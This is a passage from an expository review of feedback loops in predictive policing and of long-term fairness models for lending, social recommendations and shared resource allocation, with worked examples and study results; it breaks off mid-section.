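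This depends on officers finding an offender whenever there is one. At the other extreme, officers stop people at random. An offender's chance of arrest is then the number of officers in the district divided by its population, so equal chances across districts require patrols in proportion to population, however much crime each district has. If there are ten equally large districts and all the offenders are in one of them, patrolling this way gives up 90 percent of the arrests the department could have made.

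### What better data cannot fix

Every correction so far recovers the rate at which crimes enter the record, which may differ from the rate at which people commit them. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries a month, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other. The filter does not adjust these reports, so the first area appears to have twice as much crime and gets two-thirds of the patrols. The same bias arises if officers overlook an offence in one area that they would record in another. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work in these cases.

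Reporting does vary. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites US survey research in which victims reported only 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 percent of property crimes, and non-white victims were much less likely to report. Police behaviour also affects reporting. In one study the paper reviews, a 10 percent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5 percent increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. In another, residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Patrols can therefore make an area's reported crime too high or too low, depending on how the police treat people there.

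Semsar and colleagues describe Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá, in which the forecasts used only victims' reports. Districts where fewer victims reported crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had. Correcting this requires information from outside the police, such as a victimisation survey in each district.

Data correction also assumes a fixed crime rate to discover. Both Ensign's and Elzayn's models leave out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter crime, they weaken the loop. Suppose that in the areas with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, a full-time patrol would cut crime by a quarter and a part-time one by proportionally less. Allocating patrols by their discoveries alone then leads to a split of 33 to 67 instead of 0 to 100, because each extra patrol in the second area leaves less crime there to find.

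If arrests instead make people more likely to offend later, the loop gets stronger, and reweighting the records would not remove the difference in offending that the department had helped to create.

### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence on bias comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed an experiment that three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department ran between November 2011 and January 2013. A footnote in the published article discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of the company PredPol.

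Each day, officers got a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. The outcome for this analysis was the number of arrests of Black, Latino and white people.

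The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions stayed about the same, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst | Arrests in boxes, algorithm | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
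|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better predictions, since the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. The trial is reasonable evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. In the Southwest boxes, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests on analyst days and 76 percent on algorithm days, but with so few arrests, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The analysts' maps are also a weak benchmark for fairness, because the algorithm's maps could share their bias. Brantingham and colleagues say that the trial cannot show whether arrests are biased in general.

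The trial could not have detected a slow loop. It lasted only 167 to 239 days in each division, and a longer trial with the same design would not have detected one either. The source of the map changed at random from day to day within a division, so the crimes that officers recorded on algorithm days went into the same police records that analysts could use later. Any drift would have affected both sides of the comparison and largely cancelled out. To measure it, researchers would have to give whole areas separate records for several years and track where the patrols went.

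Brantingham and colleagues tested a system that used reported crime, whereas the most alarming simulations used only drug arrests or patrol discoveries, so the two sets of results are compatible. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds in arrests or offences that officers have discretion over.

### Patrols that add little to the record

A later experiment in Pittsburgh was designed to keep the loop weak. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, predicted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether an officer is present. They divided each of the city's six police zones into halves and alternated the extra patrols between the halves every week for a year, so no hot spot got extra patrols two weeks in a row.

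Half of the hot spots were chronic, meaning they had high crime over the past year. For the other half, a neural network predicted where crime would rise above its usual level, so a long record of crime did not by itself qualify a place. This spread the predicted patrols over 9.0 percent of the city over the year, compared with 1.8 percent for the chronic hot spots.

Hot spots with extra patrols had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the control hot spots, a reduction of 25.3 percent. Only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect. Officers made four arrests during or just after more than 24,000 patrols, two of them in response to emergency calls. Patrols that produce almost no arrests add almost nothing to arrest records, so this style of policing may counter the loop as much as any statistical correction. But the experiment did not measure stops or relations with residents,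 and because of the weekly alternation, it too could not show long-run drift.

### Which systems drifted in Baltimore

Most criticism of predictive policing leaves open whether older methods are any better. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of a conventional hot-spot map, one using a month of crime records and the other a year. Such maps smooth out the locations of past crimes without modelling how their effect fades. They simulated 300 days from January 2019 under eight scenarios, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, and two officers had a 75 percent chance.

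PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime in six. But it drifted more often than the others:

| Scenarios, out of eight, in which this got worse over time | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
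| Racial gap in average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol also drifted fastest in most scenarios on every measure except the racial gap in police share, where the one-month map was usually faster. The one-year map generally changed most slowly, and by the last day it was the most accurate system in six scenarios. This fits the urn results, in which a long record slows the loop and forgetting old data speeds it up. A city that tested these systems for a few weeks would probably choose PredPol, which might turn out to be a poor choice as it drifts.

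PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when given data on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when given data on all crimes. The second result is the opposite of what Lum and Isaac's Oakland results would suggest.

Semsar and colleagues treat the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so their simulation measures only the distortion that the loop adds to the existing record. If police had already over-recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, the resulting patrols would appear justified in the simulation. The researchers also assume that residents report 40 percent of crimes in every neighbourhood and that patrols deter nobody.

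### Current use and rules

PredPol's software is mostly no longer sold under that name. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, Los Angeles dropped it in 2020 after the city's inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, later absorbed its clients and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes. Correcting the feedback in a forecast that inaccurate would not make it useful.

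Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. The EU's AI Act bans systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover maps that forecast where crime will happen. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police data-analysis tools generally count as high-risk under the Act, and that Germany's federal and state governments are writing their own rules for them. In Britain, the campaign group Liberty, in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, calls for independent testing before any system is used and continuous monitoring afterwards. Monitoring matters most for feedback, because a system can pass its initial test and drift later.

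US law enforcement still uses prediction to target people. A September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* section describes a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learn only from the drivers the police stop, their data have the same gap as a patrol record.

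## The view that equal treatment in every round breaks the loop

A feedback loop can form even with perfect data. *Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) describes an allocator that never misjudges anyone and still ends up giving everything to one group. The allocator avoids this if it follows demographic parity, selecting from both groups at equal rates in every round. This is probably the best mathematical case for equal treatment, and most objections concern the model's assumptions about how an award affects the recipient.

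### A loop that parity stops

Each person has a score, and the allocator gives its n places to the n highest scorers, who by assumption are the only people who would succeed. The places could be loans, jobs or release on bail. Scores in a group follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so the fraction of the group above a cut-off θ is

P = e^(−θ/μ).

The allocator sets θ so that n people clear it. By the next round, each group's mean has become

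(1 − α)μ + βP.

Here α is the fraction of their score that people lose each round, for example because borrowers have living costs, and β is the boost from a positive decision. The boost raises the mean of the whole group, including members who were turned down.

In Paaßen and colleagues' example, a protected group of 100 and another group of 200 compete for 50 places in each round, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. Suppose the protected group starts with a mean of 1.5 and the other group with 1.75. On the average path, the protected group gets 13.7 places in the first round, 8.5 in the fourth and 0.2 in the seventh. Its mean goes to zero, while the other group's settles at (β/α) × 50/200 = 2.5.

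This happens because a small difference in means makes a larger difference at the top of the distribution. When the groups' means are nearly equal, a group with a 1 percent higher mean gets about ln(1/P) percent more places per member, where P is the overall selection rate. With 50 places for 300 people, that is about 1.8 percent more, so the rule behaves much like an urn with a feedback exponent of 1.8. A small gap in means grows by about 40 percent per round.

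Under parity, the allocator takes the top sixth of each group, and each group's mean μ becomes (1 − α)μ + β/6 after every round. The only fixed point is 5/3 for both groups, and the gap between the means halves every round. With a fixed number of places, parity reserves all of them for the groups in proportion to population. In the first round, about three places go to people outside the overall top 50. Once the means are equal, the top sixth of each group is also the top sixth overall, so parity no longer causes any errors.

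The allocator can't then drop the parity requirement, because equality is unstable without it, as in an urn with an exponent above 1. Parity also has a lasting drawback if the allocator cares how good its winners are. The 50 winners average 4.7 under parity and 6.0 if they all come from one group, though the population's average score is 5/3 either way.

The loop also depends on scarcity. In the model, equality is unstable only if the allocator selects fewer than about 37 percent of people. Above that, small gaps close even if parity isn't imposed, although a group that starts far enough behind can still lose everything. Paaßen and colleagues present the model as proof that such situations can exist, not as a description of every allocation.

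The model's most important assumption is that a positive decision always helps the recipient, so nobody in it gets a loan, defaults and ends up worse off.

### When a loan harms the borrower

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) included that possibility in its one-step lending model, which Jabbari and Wang later extended. In that model, a default lowers the applicant's score, while a refusal leaves it unchanged.

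Liu and colleagues summarise the effects in an outcome curve, which shows how a group's average score changes as the lender makes loans to more of its members. The curve rises at first because the lender starts with the members who have the highest scores, and they are likely to repay. It peaks when the next borrower's score would not change on average, and then falls.

Suppose a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the score on average if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 67 percent. The lender earns 1 from a repayment and loses 4 on a default, so it needs a repayment chance of 80 percent to break even. Group A has 100 members in five tiers of 20, with repayment chances of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent.

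| Part of group A that gets loans | Repayment chance in the last tier served | Average change in group A's score | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | Profit-maximising choice |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 | Improvement |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 | Relative harm |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 | Active harm |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 | Active harm |

"Relative harm" means the group does worse than it would under a lender that maximised profit. "Active harm" means its average score falls. Between the two, at a lending rate of about 65 percent, the average score does not change.

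Group B has 900 members, of whom 80 percent have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest a 30 percent chance. A profit-maximising lender serves 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. If it must obey parity, it could cut lending to group B, but it would give up hundreds of good loans. Raising group A's rate to 80 percent costs less, even with the losses. On average, 32 of the 80 borrowers in group A then default, and the group's score falls by 12 points instead of rising by 10.5. Equality of opportunity does less damage, because the lender serves about 74 percent of group A and the group's score falls by 7 points.

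The result depends on group A being small. If both groups were the same size, bad loans to group A would cost the lender too much, so it would meet parity by lending to 40 percent of each group. That is the best possible rate for group A, but it halves lending to group B. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that either criterion can cause harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population. Profit maximisation never causes active harm in their model, because they assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to profit the lender than to benefit the borrower.

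The researchers tested the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, using population shares of 18 percent for Black people and 82 percent for white people. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equality of opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness criterion led to enough lending to cause active harm. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the score changes of +75 and −150 points, so the experiment doesn't show that parity would have harmed actual borrowers.

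The same paper also shows that both fairness criteria can improve on profit maximisation, as they do for the equal-sized groups. They are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group, because it then lends too little to begin with. Under parity, the lender never lends less to that group than a profit-maximiser would. It can lend less under equality of opportunity if the group is so unequal internally that a profit-maximiser would already reach most of its good borrowers.

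As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on the lender's lost profit. In the example, the lender would lend to 40 percent of group A if the limit allowed it, and would not have to lend less to group B. But it would need to predict how loans change people's scores, which is much harder than counting loans.

Later papers sometimes cite this work for more than it shows. Jabbari and Wang describe it as a result about enforcing fairness repeatedly, but the model covers a single round. Liu and colleagues say the model could run for longer, in which case wider economic changes might matter more than lending decisions.

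### A little parity

A lender can choose a policy between full parity and none. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to lenders that consider both fairness and their own losses. Each lender chooses its policy using current applicants, and the researchers then compare the policies on the applicants who return with changed scores.

Suppose a lender just breaks even on a borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If a repayment raises that chance to 85 percent, the next loan earns an expected 0.25. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in expected future profit, which makes it worthwhile to lend even to people slightly below the break-even point.

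Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, if a lender gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy is at least as good on both profit and fairness after one round, and better on one of them. The proof is simplest if fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, which never requires the lender to cut anyone's lending rate. If fairness means equalising the groups, the proof also requires that the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing good borrowers in the other group, and that the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other. In their tests on the credit-score data, small fairness weights did worse under all three score-change ratios they tried.

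This fits the five-tier example, in which raising the share of group A that received loans from 20 to 40 percent helped the group, but raising it to 80 percent hurt it. According to the paper, a lender that measures success by the accuracy of its decisions can also be misled. Defaults can improve its results because people whose scores have collapsed are easy to classify. Its performance may therefore look better as its applicants become less able to repay.

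### Lending that splits groups apart

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, follow lending over many rounds and reach a more favourable conclusion about parity. If a lender serves a fraction p of a group and those borrowers have an average repayment chance of m, the whole group's average in the next round is

β × p × m + ν × (1 − p).

In their main example, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2. Everyone the lender refuses therefore counts as having a 20 percent chance in the next round, however good their chance was before. The lender earns 25 percent interest and values each round's profit at 60 percent of the previous round's.

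If the lender chooses the best policy for each group separately, groups that start with an average repayment chance of at least 76 percent end up at 97.6 percent. Groups that start lower end up at 61.7 percent. The lender will accept losses on a group while the group improves, but only if the profits arrive soon enough. Otherwise, it gives up on the group and may require that group's members to have a higher chance of repaying than members of the stronger group.

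A lender that ignores the future applies the same 80 percent threshold to everyone, and the groups converge instead of splitting. Looking ahead also closed the gap in Jabbari and Wang's simulations, but their lender planned for 100 rounds. Williams and Kolter's lender is patient enough to invest in the stronger group but not in the weaker one.

They prove that the groups converge under demographic parity, equality of opportunity or a single threshold for everyone, all of which prevent the lender from setting a higher bar for the weaker group. The proof requires the interest rate to stay below about four times the loan, which is hardly restrictive. It also assumes that a lender under a fairness constraint would never lend to people so unlikely to repay that the loan lowers their group's average. That assumption is safe for a lender dealing with one group. If the weaker group is small, however,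 parity could lead the lender to make such loans, as it did in the bank example.

They then applied the model to essentially the same credit-score data that Liu and colleagues used. Without constraints, the white group became much better off and the Black group stagnated. Equality of opportunity improved both groups. A single threshold made the two groups equal but left both worse off than any other policy did. Parity temporarily harmed the white group, but both groups eventually became better off than at the start. Liu and colleagues had found that parity harmed the Black group, so the assumptions about how loans change people matter more here than the data.

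The two papers also disagree about errors. In Williams and Kolter's model, the two groups can still converge if the lender's errors are equal for both, but if the lender judges one group less accurately than the other, no fairness constraint makes them converge except by coincidence. Liu and colleagues found that errors strengthen the case for fairness criteria, but they considered a lender that underestimates a whole group, which parity offsets by increasing the number of loans. In Williams and Kolter's model, errors scramble the ranking within a group, so some loans go to the wrong people, and making more loans doesn't fix that.

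### Groups that differ only at the start

In Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, people decide whether to become qualified by copying their neighbours. Suppose 60 percent of people in the north and 40 percent in the south would repay a loan, and the two communities have no contact with each other. A bank uses the same credit-score cut-off for both. If s is the fraction of a community that is qualified, the next round's fraction is

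s × W₁ / (W₁s + W₀(1 − s)),

where W₁ is how well qualified people do on average and W₀ is how well unqualified people do. Both depend only on the cut-off, so they are the same in the north and the south.

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of being qualified by W₁/W₀ in both communities. The odds are 1.5 in the north and 0.67 in the south, and their ratio stays at 2.25. Under the settings of Raab and Liu's main simulation, the odds stop changing when about 43 percent of the whole population is qualified. If the communities are equally large, that leaves the north at 53 percent and the south at 33 percent, so the gap persists but doesn't escalate.

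The single cut-off already satisfies equalized odds, because the chance of a loan is the same in both communities for qualified people, and likewise for unqualified people. A more generous cut-off for everyone can narrow the gap, but the effect generally lasts only as long as that cut-off stays in place.

Demographic parity also fails in the simulation. It forces the bank to accept many unqualified people in the trailing community. Their neighbours see that people can do well without qualifying, so the community stays less qualified and depends on lenient treatment, which the economists Coate and Loury called a "patronizing equilibrium". This happens largely because Raab and Liu gave an unqualified person with a loan a success value of 5.5, and a qualified person with a loan only 1.0. If defaulting hurt the borrower, neighbours would have less reason to copy it.

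Two policies did close the gap in the simulation. One is for the bank to choose the most profitable cut-off for each community separately. The other is a feedback controller, which measures the gap in each round and adjusts the cut-offs in proportion to it. For two communities, with ε as the strength of the intervention:

- change in the north's cut-off = −ε × gap × (south's population share) / (s(1 − s) in the north)
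- change in the south's cut-off = +ε × gap × (north's population share) / (s(1 − s) in the south)

The controller makes loans harder to get in the south, where fewer people are qualified, and easier to get in the north. With these payoffs, stricter lending hurts unqualified people more than qualified people, so qualifying becomes relatively more attractive. The adjustment leaves the overall qualification rate unchanged and shrinks to zero as the gap closes. Many people would object to closing a gap by being stricter with the disadvantaged group. Raab and Liu point out that the bank could lower both cut-offs at the same time, so that nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have received.

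They consider the complete isolation of the groups their weakest assumption and expect that even limited contact would close the gap under a single cut-off. Separate rules aren't reliable in other models either. Microsoft Research described a 2020 model in which people weigh the cost of becoming qualified against their group's chance of selection. If the institution can't judge qualifications perfectly, a separate rule can keep a group at a low qualification rate that a common rule would have raised. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified, for example through tuition support, always helped the disadvantaged group in that model. Paying for test preparation is different because it may raise scores without making anyone more qualified.

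### Equal exposure without equal connections

Parity may also fail because it equalises the wrong thing. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* gives an example from a simulated social network of 1,000 members, 65 percent of whom belonged to the majority. Each time the service made suggestions, it showed a member 20 people, favouring those the member was most likely to connect with. Without intervention, the majority's lead grew from 30 to 60 percent.

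Without intervention, majority members received 75.5 percent of the exposure in these lists. Demographic parity reduced this to 66.3 percent, close to their share of the population. The gap in network size still grew, although more slowly, and the average minority member gained only 2.1 more connections over the 2,500 steps than without intervention. People shown in the lists gained a connection only if they were accepted, and majority members were more likely to be accepted.

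The researchers then equalised the expected number of new connections that people got from being suggested to others. Majority members received 65.4 percent of those connections, almost exactly the target. But their share was 68.7 percent when the count also included connections gained by the people viewing the suggestions. Members with larger networks saw suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw, and neither intervention changed these patterns. The average minority member gained 2.6 extra connections, but the gap continued to grow.

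A simplified urn model separates these effects. Newcomers join in proportion to each group's population share, and each makes one connection. Suppose they have a 70 percent chance of accepting a suggested contact from their own group and a 30 percent chance of accepting one from the other group. The paper's equations then imply that majority members' networks end up larger on average than minority members', by about 13 percent without intervention and 8 percent under parity. Parity stops large networks from attracting extra exposure, but people still prefer their own group, which benefits the larger one.

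To equalise the networks in this model, the service has to reject some suggestions at a rate that changes with the minority's current share of connections. Even this works only if both groups seek suggestions in proportion to their size.

### Why the models disagree

For the five-tier group in the lending example, parity does harm in one model and good in another, even with identical loans, because the models differ in what happens to people the lender refuses. In Liu and colleagues' model, raising the lending rate from 20 to 80 percent turns a gain of 10.5 points into a loss of 12. Under Williams and Kolter's equation, the group's average repayment chance, which starts at 50 percent, would fall to 34 percent at the lower lending rate and rise to 52 percent at the higher one.

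Liu and colleagues assume that refusal leaves people where they were, so a loan has to leave them better off than before to do good. In Williams and Kolter's model, refusal is so damaging that a loan is better for the group whenever the borrower has at least about a 20 percent chance of repaying. In *Dynamic fairness*, everyone's score decays, and only new awards replace what they lose. The results of Wu and colleagues' comparison of welfare policies also depended on how much damage neglect does.

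| Model | Does selection help on average? | Does failure harm? | Do groups differ only in their starting point? | Does parity work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paaßen and colleagues | Always | No | Yes, apart from size | Yes, for as long as it stays in force |
| Liu and colleagues | Only if the chance of repaying is high enough (67% in the experiment) | Yes | No, their score distributions can differ in shape | Sometimes, and it can backfire |
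| Williams and Kolter | Yes, if the chance of repaying is above about 20% | Yes, but refusal is often worse | Yes, if errors are equal | Yes |
| Raab and Liu | Only indirectly, through what neighbours copy | Not in the main simulation | Yes, apart from size | No |
| Connection recommendations | Yes, it adds connections | No | No, also in size and personal characteristics | It slows the growth of the gap |

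Parity can therefore fail even when groups differ only in their starting point, as Raab and Liu's model shows. For parity to work, receiving the resource must also matter more than how people respond to an easier standard, and parity must cover whatever feeds into the next round. For the social network, that is new connections, not exposure.

In their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) caution that off-the-shelf fairness methods may not produce long-term fairness. Most of the lending results above assume that the lender knows everyone's chance of repaying. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) relaxes this assumption by dealing with censored feedback.

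None of the five models uses data on how people changed after receiving or being refused an award. The credit data supply starting scores and repayment rates, and the researchers assumed the rest. Someone choosing a rule for a real programme would need to know how people just below the current cut-off fare when they get the resource, compared with similar people who don't. Defaulting on a loan can easily leave a borrower worse off than being refused one, so full parity is risky if the disadvantaged group is small and many of its members are unlikely to repay. The case for parity is stronger for fellowships, because a failed project probably harms a researcher much less than a default harms a borrower.

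## The view that fairness has to be kept across rounds

Equal treatment in each round does not correct inequality from earlier rounds. When the foundation switched to an equal split after its first year, the north stayed 20 fellowships ahead permanently. The foundation's tally drives the loop when past awards earn a region more fellowships. People who want fairness across rounds would count past awards against a region instead, which can reverse the loop. After a first year split 60 to 40 in the north's favor, the foundation would give the north 40 fellowships and the south 60 the next year, bringing both totals to 100, and then split the budget evenly.

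### Why the rule needs the record

The problem is worse if the resource can't be divided. Suppose the foundation awards one fellowship per round. If it ignores past awards, the fairest method is a lottery that gives both regions the same chance each time. But the gap between their totals tends to grow, from a typical 10 fellowships after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000. If the foundation instead gives each fellowship to whichever region has fewer, the gap never exceeds one.

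A weaker version of this rule is an urn with a negative feedback exponent. With k = −1, a region that holds 60 percent of past awards has a 40 percent chance of winning the next one. The typical gap after 10,000 awards is still about 58 awards, so lowering the leader's chance of winning is much less effective than simply letting the other region catch up.

Equal rates in every round don't guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves half of the good borrowers in each group one year and 90 percent the next. If group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 300 in the second, and group B has 300 and then 100, the lender has approved 80 percent of A's good borrowers and 60 percent of B's. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), which introduced Google's tools for simulating such systems, reports that a lender that followed equality of opportunity at every step still had unequal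 rates over the whole simulation.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that fairness often depends on the whole history of decisions and on when it is assessed. They imagine sending 40,000 vaccines to each of two countries over four months. One plan supplies country A for the first two months and country B for the last two, while the other sends each country 10,000 a month. Both plans end with equal totals, but under the first, A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three. Making up a shortfall later may be too late for people who fell ill in the meantime. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

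### Five customers and one doughnut

Alamdari and colleagues' main test is a shop that bakes one doughnut per step and has five regular customers. Each customer is at the counter with some fixed probability. The server chooses one customer, and the doughnut goes to waste if that person isn't there. After each step, the server's score is

the sum, over the five customers, of ln(1 + doughnuts received so far).

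This is the logarithm of Nash welfare, which is the product of people's totals. It rewards both efficiency and equality, because every doughnut adds to the score but adds less if the customer has already had many. A customer's first doughnut adds 0.69 and the twentieth adds 0.05.

| Split of 100 doughnuts | Score at the end |
|---|---|
| 20 each | 15.2 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 | 12.6 |
| All 100 to one customer | 4.6 |

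The server tries to maximise the total score over all 100 steps, with later scores discounted and a wasted doughnut earning nothing. An early imbalance therefore counts even if the server later corrects it. Equal totals may also be impossible, since a customer who is there one step in ten can receive only about ten doughnuts, however much the server favours them.

The researchers trained several programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The best one stored every customer's total. After serving a customer, it also calculated what the same decision would have been worth if the earlier totals had been different, so it could learn from many imagined histories at each real step. The same method also worked best in a lending simulation, where the programs had to keep the number of loans to two groups similar. All of them still reached the required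 10 percent profit margin.

### Letting old awards fade

Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a finite memory can't track every measure of how people have fared, and a running total with no upper limit is one that it can't. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old awards fade instead:

new record = γ × old record + value of this round's award.

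Past awards keep their full weight when γ = 1 and carry none when γ = 0. An award loses half its weight in about 6.6 rounds when γ = 0.9, and in about 69 rounds when γ = 0.99.

Their case for fading is that full memory makes learning intractable. Suppose an award is worth at most 1 and the program rounds each person's record to the nearest tenth. Under full memory, a record can take about 1,000 values after 100 rounds and 100,000 after 10,000. With ten people, the number of possible combinations is that figure to the tenth power, so the program keeps reaching new ones. Under fading with γ = 0.99, no record can exceed 100, so each person's record can take at most about 1,000 values, regardless of the number of rounds.

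Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten people who compete for two units per round. Two of them nearly always gain more from a unit than the others, so a program that looks only at the current round tends to favour them. Full memory worked well for up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it was no better than no memory. Programs with fading memory kept inequality low even at 10,000 rounds, provided γ suited the goal. A γ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but raising the lowest record required 0.99, because most awards don't change who is worst off and the program learns little from them.

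This result is about training programs and doesn't show that full memory is a bad basis for fairness. Every program trained for a million steps, which is 10,000 complete runs of 100 rounds but only 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. A simple rule to serve whoever has the lowest total needs no training and works for any number of rounds. There are also other ways to keep the numbers small. For example, one of Alamdari and colleagues' programs subtracts the lowest total from everyone's, which works as long as the totals stay close together.

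With fading memory, an allocator does not fully close gaps from earlier rounds. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and receives one unit in each, and then Bob joins. With full memory, an allocator that always helps whoever is behind gives Bob the next ten units. With γ = 0.9, he gets five in a row before they start taking turns, and Alice stays about five units ahead. Kumar and Yeoh think closing the whole gap could be unfair to Alice, since nobody went without while she was alone. But the same formula also reduces the weight of real exclusion, so if each round is a year, a refusal 30 years ago has about 4 percent of its original weight. Kumar and Yeoh accept that full memory is especially relevant to long-term health care and education funding, where historical disparities matter.

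Giving priority to newcomers because their record is blank also creates an opportunity for cheating, since someone who has already received a lot can gain by leaving and registering again under another name. The allocator can prevent this by starting newcomers at the current average, but then a newcomer who really was excluded gets no compensation.

Forgetting past rounds is less dangerous when the record counts against past winners, because it only weakens the correction. In the urn models, it can turn a lasting split into a monopoly.

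### Repaying people who gave way

Equal totals are a poor target if people want the resource at different times. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study shared pools, such as computers that several laboratories buy together. In each round, a common rule raises the smallest allocation as far as possible relative to what each member contributed, without giving anyone more than they asked for. It has three attractive properties:

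- It is efficient, because no machine sits idle or goes to someone who doesn't want it while another member needs it.
- It is strategyproof, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting what they need.
- Nobody does worse than they would have done alone with their own machines.

Dividing resources fairly within each round can still lead to very unequal totals. Suppose three laboratories contribute one machine each. Two of them want two machines in every round, and the third wants none until the last round, when it wants six.

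| Laboratory | Wanted in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Raising the minimum each round | Total | Repaying lenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Second | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Third | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |

All three laboratories want six machines in total. The third lends its machine twice, but the rule does not account for this, so the laboratory gets only an equal share in the last round. The largest total can exceed the smallest by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of members.

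Zahedi and Freeman's alternative, LendRecoup, gives a laboratory one credit for each machine it lends and takes one away for each it borrows. After two rounds the third laboratory has 2 credits, and the others have −1 each. Each laboratory's claim is its contribution plus its credits, so the claims in the last round are 0, 0 and 3. LendRecoup meets these claims as far as it can before sharing out anything left over. Zahedi and Freeman call a rule credit fair if lenders earn claims, borrowers owe them, and the total number of credits never grows. A member's guaranteed minimum may also fall only by what they owe, and nobody may get more than their claim while someone who wants more gets less than theirs.

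Merely equalising the totals can leave members worse off than if they had never joined, so it would not protect lenders in the same way. Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules in 50 simulations of 50 members over 500 rounds, using records of processor demand in a Google computing cluster.

| Rule | Members who did worse than alone | Lowest total as a fraction of the highest, per unit contributed |
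|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum each round | 0% | 0.08 |
| Equalise totals so far | 36% | 0.40 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 0.26 |

The average loss for the worst-off member under the second rule was only about 4 percent. The rules' ranking on equality also depends on how equality is measured. When Zahedi and Freeman compared members' gains from sharing, raising the minimum each round gave the smallest spread between the best and worst results, and equalising totals gave the largest.

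### Why repayment invites gaming

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be credit fair, efficient and strategyproof if it is also anonymous, meaning that swapping two members' names simply swaps their allocations. Their proof is an example with three members who contribute one unit each:

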